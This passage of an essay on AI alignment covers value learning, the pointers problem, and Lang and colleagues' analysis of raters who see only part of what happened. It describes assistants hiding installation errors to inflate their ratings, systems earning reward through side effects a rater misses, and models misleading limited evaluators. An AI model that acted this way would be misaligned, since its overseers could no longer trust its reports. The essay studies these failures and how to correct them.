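Some basic values also started as means to something else. Marklund and colleagues mention the evolutionary explanation of why desires for food and play seem built in, even though they contribute only indirectly to reproduction. A man playing football on Sunday isn't trying to have more descendants. If a system traced his love of football to its evolutionary origin and pursued reproduction instead, it would serve a goal he doesn't have.

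The method is therefore most convincing for large catastrophes. An event that kills millions of people damages nearly everything anyone cares about, so a system that had missed several basic values would still predict that people don't want it. The method is less convincing for a plan that improves everything on the system's list but destroys one thing that isn't on it, such as clearing the tigers' last forest to build hospitals. A powerful optimiser may be especially likely to choose such plans, because it wouldn't count the loss of something missing from its list.

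### Ranking worlds from pictures

Even with a complete list of values, a system would still have to tell whether the world satisfies them. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country few people hear about. The pictures don't show it, so he ranks this world as high as one without the genocide. In another world, mass graves appear in a news broadcast, and he ranks it low. The AI may conclude that he objects to mass graves appearing in the news, and then choose worlds where the killing goes unreported.

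Wentworth explains the error by treating a person as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning the person can't observe them directly and infers them from what she sees and hears. She can see a smile, for example, but not the happiness behind it. Her utility depends on whether people are actually happy, but she can only base her choices on her estimate of that. An observer could explain the same choices by saying that she cares about the estimate itself.

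Better evidence about a person's choices wouldn't solve this. She may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is alive and happy, even though she will never find out and can do nothing about it. None of her choices depend on that hope.

The AI could describe its possible actions and ask her to rank those instead of pictures. But she would have to foresee all their consequences, and some actions might not fit into her understanding of the world at all. For example, a medieval farmer couldn't usefully rank proposals for genetic engineering.

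The second part of the problem is translation. The attributes a person cares about are variables in her own model of the world, and the AI's model may divide the world up differently. The AI will repeat her errors if it plans with her model, but its own model may contain nothing that corresponds to the attribute. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. He is more hopeful about trees, because anyone studying the Earth, even an alien, would find it useful to notice that trees resemble each other.

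Van Roy raises a similar difficulty for reward learning. A person may track a situation using her own mental categories, so an algorithm has to learn both those categories and how much she values each one. If an insurance website leaves out drug payments, its designers can add a column for them, but they can't do this for a concept the system lacks.

### Does the problem survive capable assistants?

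Translating human concepts into a machine's terms looks easier now that we have modern chat assistants. A robot controlled by one may well hand you the butter when you ask for it, although nobody has identified which numbers inside the model represent butter. A system trained on so much human writing probably has concepts close to many of ours.

But a system can understand what someone wants without pursuing it. Suppose developers train a system to get an engineer to press a button, and she promises to press it in return for a good design for a fusion power plant. The system may understand perfectly that she doesn't want dangerous side effects, but it can still earn its reward with a design whose side effects she won't notice until after she presses the button. So capable assistants may have solved much of the translation problem, but developers still need a training signal that depends on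 the attribute and not on the engineer's impression of it.

A more sceptical objection is that people care only about appearances. Most of us say we value the happiness of strangers but give them little money, and perhaps we want our friends to be truly happy only because a pretence would eventually come out. But small donations show that we give strangers' happiness little weight, not that we care only about its appearance. People also care about the truth in cases where a pretence would never come out. For example, few people who would pay to have their name engraved on a spacecraft about to leave the solar system would pay as much merely to *believe* it was there.

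An AI that spent a little effort on the ghosts would do no great damage. A harder case is a woman whose whole way of life is meant to please the spirits of her ancestors. If she came to believe there were no spirits, she might give up the rituals or keep them for her family's sake. Her present beliefs don't determine which, so a system can't delete the spirits from her model and leave everything else as it was.

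One proposal is to revise a person's concepts and beliefs only in ways she would accept on reflection. This works well for the buyer of plan B, who would trust an accurate calculation of her drug payments over her own guess, but less well for someone whose reflections change with the setting, as Joe's did at the mirror and at the cafeteria counter.

### What a rater can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a narrower version of the problem mathematically. Their rater and AI system agree about what the world contains, but the rater sees only part of what happened. Let s be the full sequence of events, G(s) its true total reward, and o what the rater sees. She chooses between sequences by the logit formula, using the reward she expects given what she saw:

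$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here B is her belief about what happened. A standard reward model assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good each sequence looks to her instead of how good it is. Her overestimate of a sequence is the amount by which Ḡ exceeds G, and her underestimate is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained system with one that behaves as well as possible:

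- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the system by more on average, and its behaviour looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the system by less on average, but its true results are worse.

The second failure may seem odd because it gives the rater a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, leaving no time to plan his next steps.

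In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. The assistant has already installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and a visible failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a command that hides error messages, but then a failure subtracts 6 because the rater dislikes hidden errors.

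Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. If the log contains no message about CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after installing the driver, for a total of 1, or failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. Such a log therefore has an expected value of −2 to her, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
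|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

When a user chooses an assistant that hides errors over one that shows them, training on her choices reinforces hiding errors, even though she would benefit more from seeing them. This is deceptive inflation, and it can happen without the assistant intending to deceive anyone.

A more suspicious rater would prevent it. If she thought a silent log had more than a 5/6 chance of hiding a failure, she would rate it below a visible failure. But suspicion can cause the other problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, she values stopping at −4.4 and trying openly at −2.5. The assistant then learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just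 to show that it isn't hiding anything. Its true average score is −2.5, instead of the 1 it would get by stopping.

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when the same events always produce the same observations. If training favours suboptimal behaviour over optimal behaviour, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Their raters are simulated and choose by a simple formula, but Lang and colleagues also cite 2024 experiments in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had limited information or time.

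### When modelling the rater's view helps

If developers knew exactly what the rater saw and believed, they could account for this when learning from her choices. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices would then determine each sequence's true total reward, up to a constant, unless a different set of rewards would lead to exactly the same choices.

In the CUDA example, different sets of rewards can produce the same ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used a command that would have hidden errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. If both are worth 11 points, she will rate the log at 11. She would also rate it at 11 if success with the hiding command were worth 21 points and success without it were worth 1. A system that adopted the second set of values would hide errors, and no further comparisons of logs could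 correct it.

The ambiguity disappears in a second example, in which an assistant installs the programming language Python and then a package called NumPy. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after Python. But the same individual steps appear in other sequences with unambiguous logs. Comparing those sequences reveals the value of stopping, and the rater's judgment of the log with no NumPy message then reveals the value of a successful installation.

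Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated settings where standard training had chosen the wrong behaviour. It led to the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards.

In practice, nobody has a full list of a rater's beliefs, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them. Developers could also show the rater more. If the log recorded every command, she could see whether the assistant had tried to hide errors, and nobody would need to model her suspicions. Real logs can run to thousands of lines, so developers might have to inspect a few cases in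 full and rely on partial views for the rest. The rater could also question the assistant about what it did, but someone would have to make sure its answers were true.
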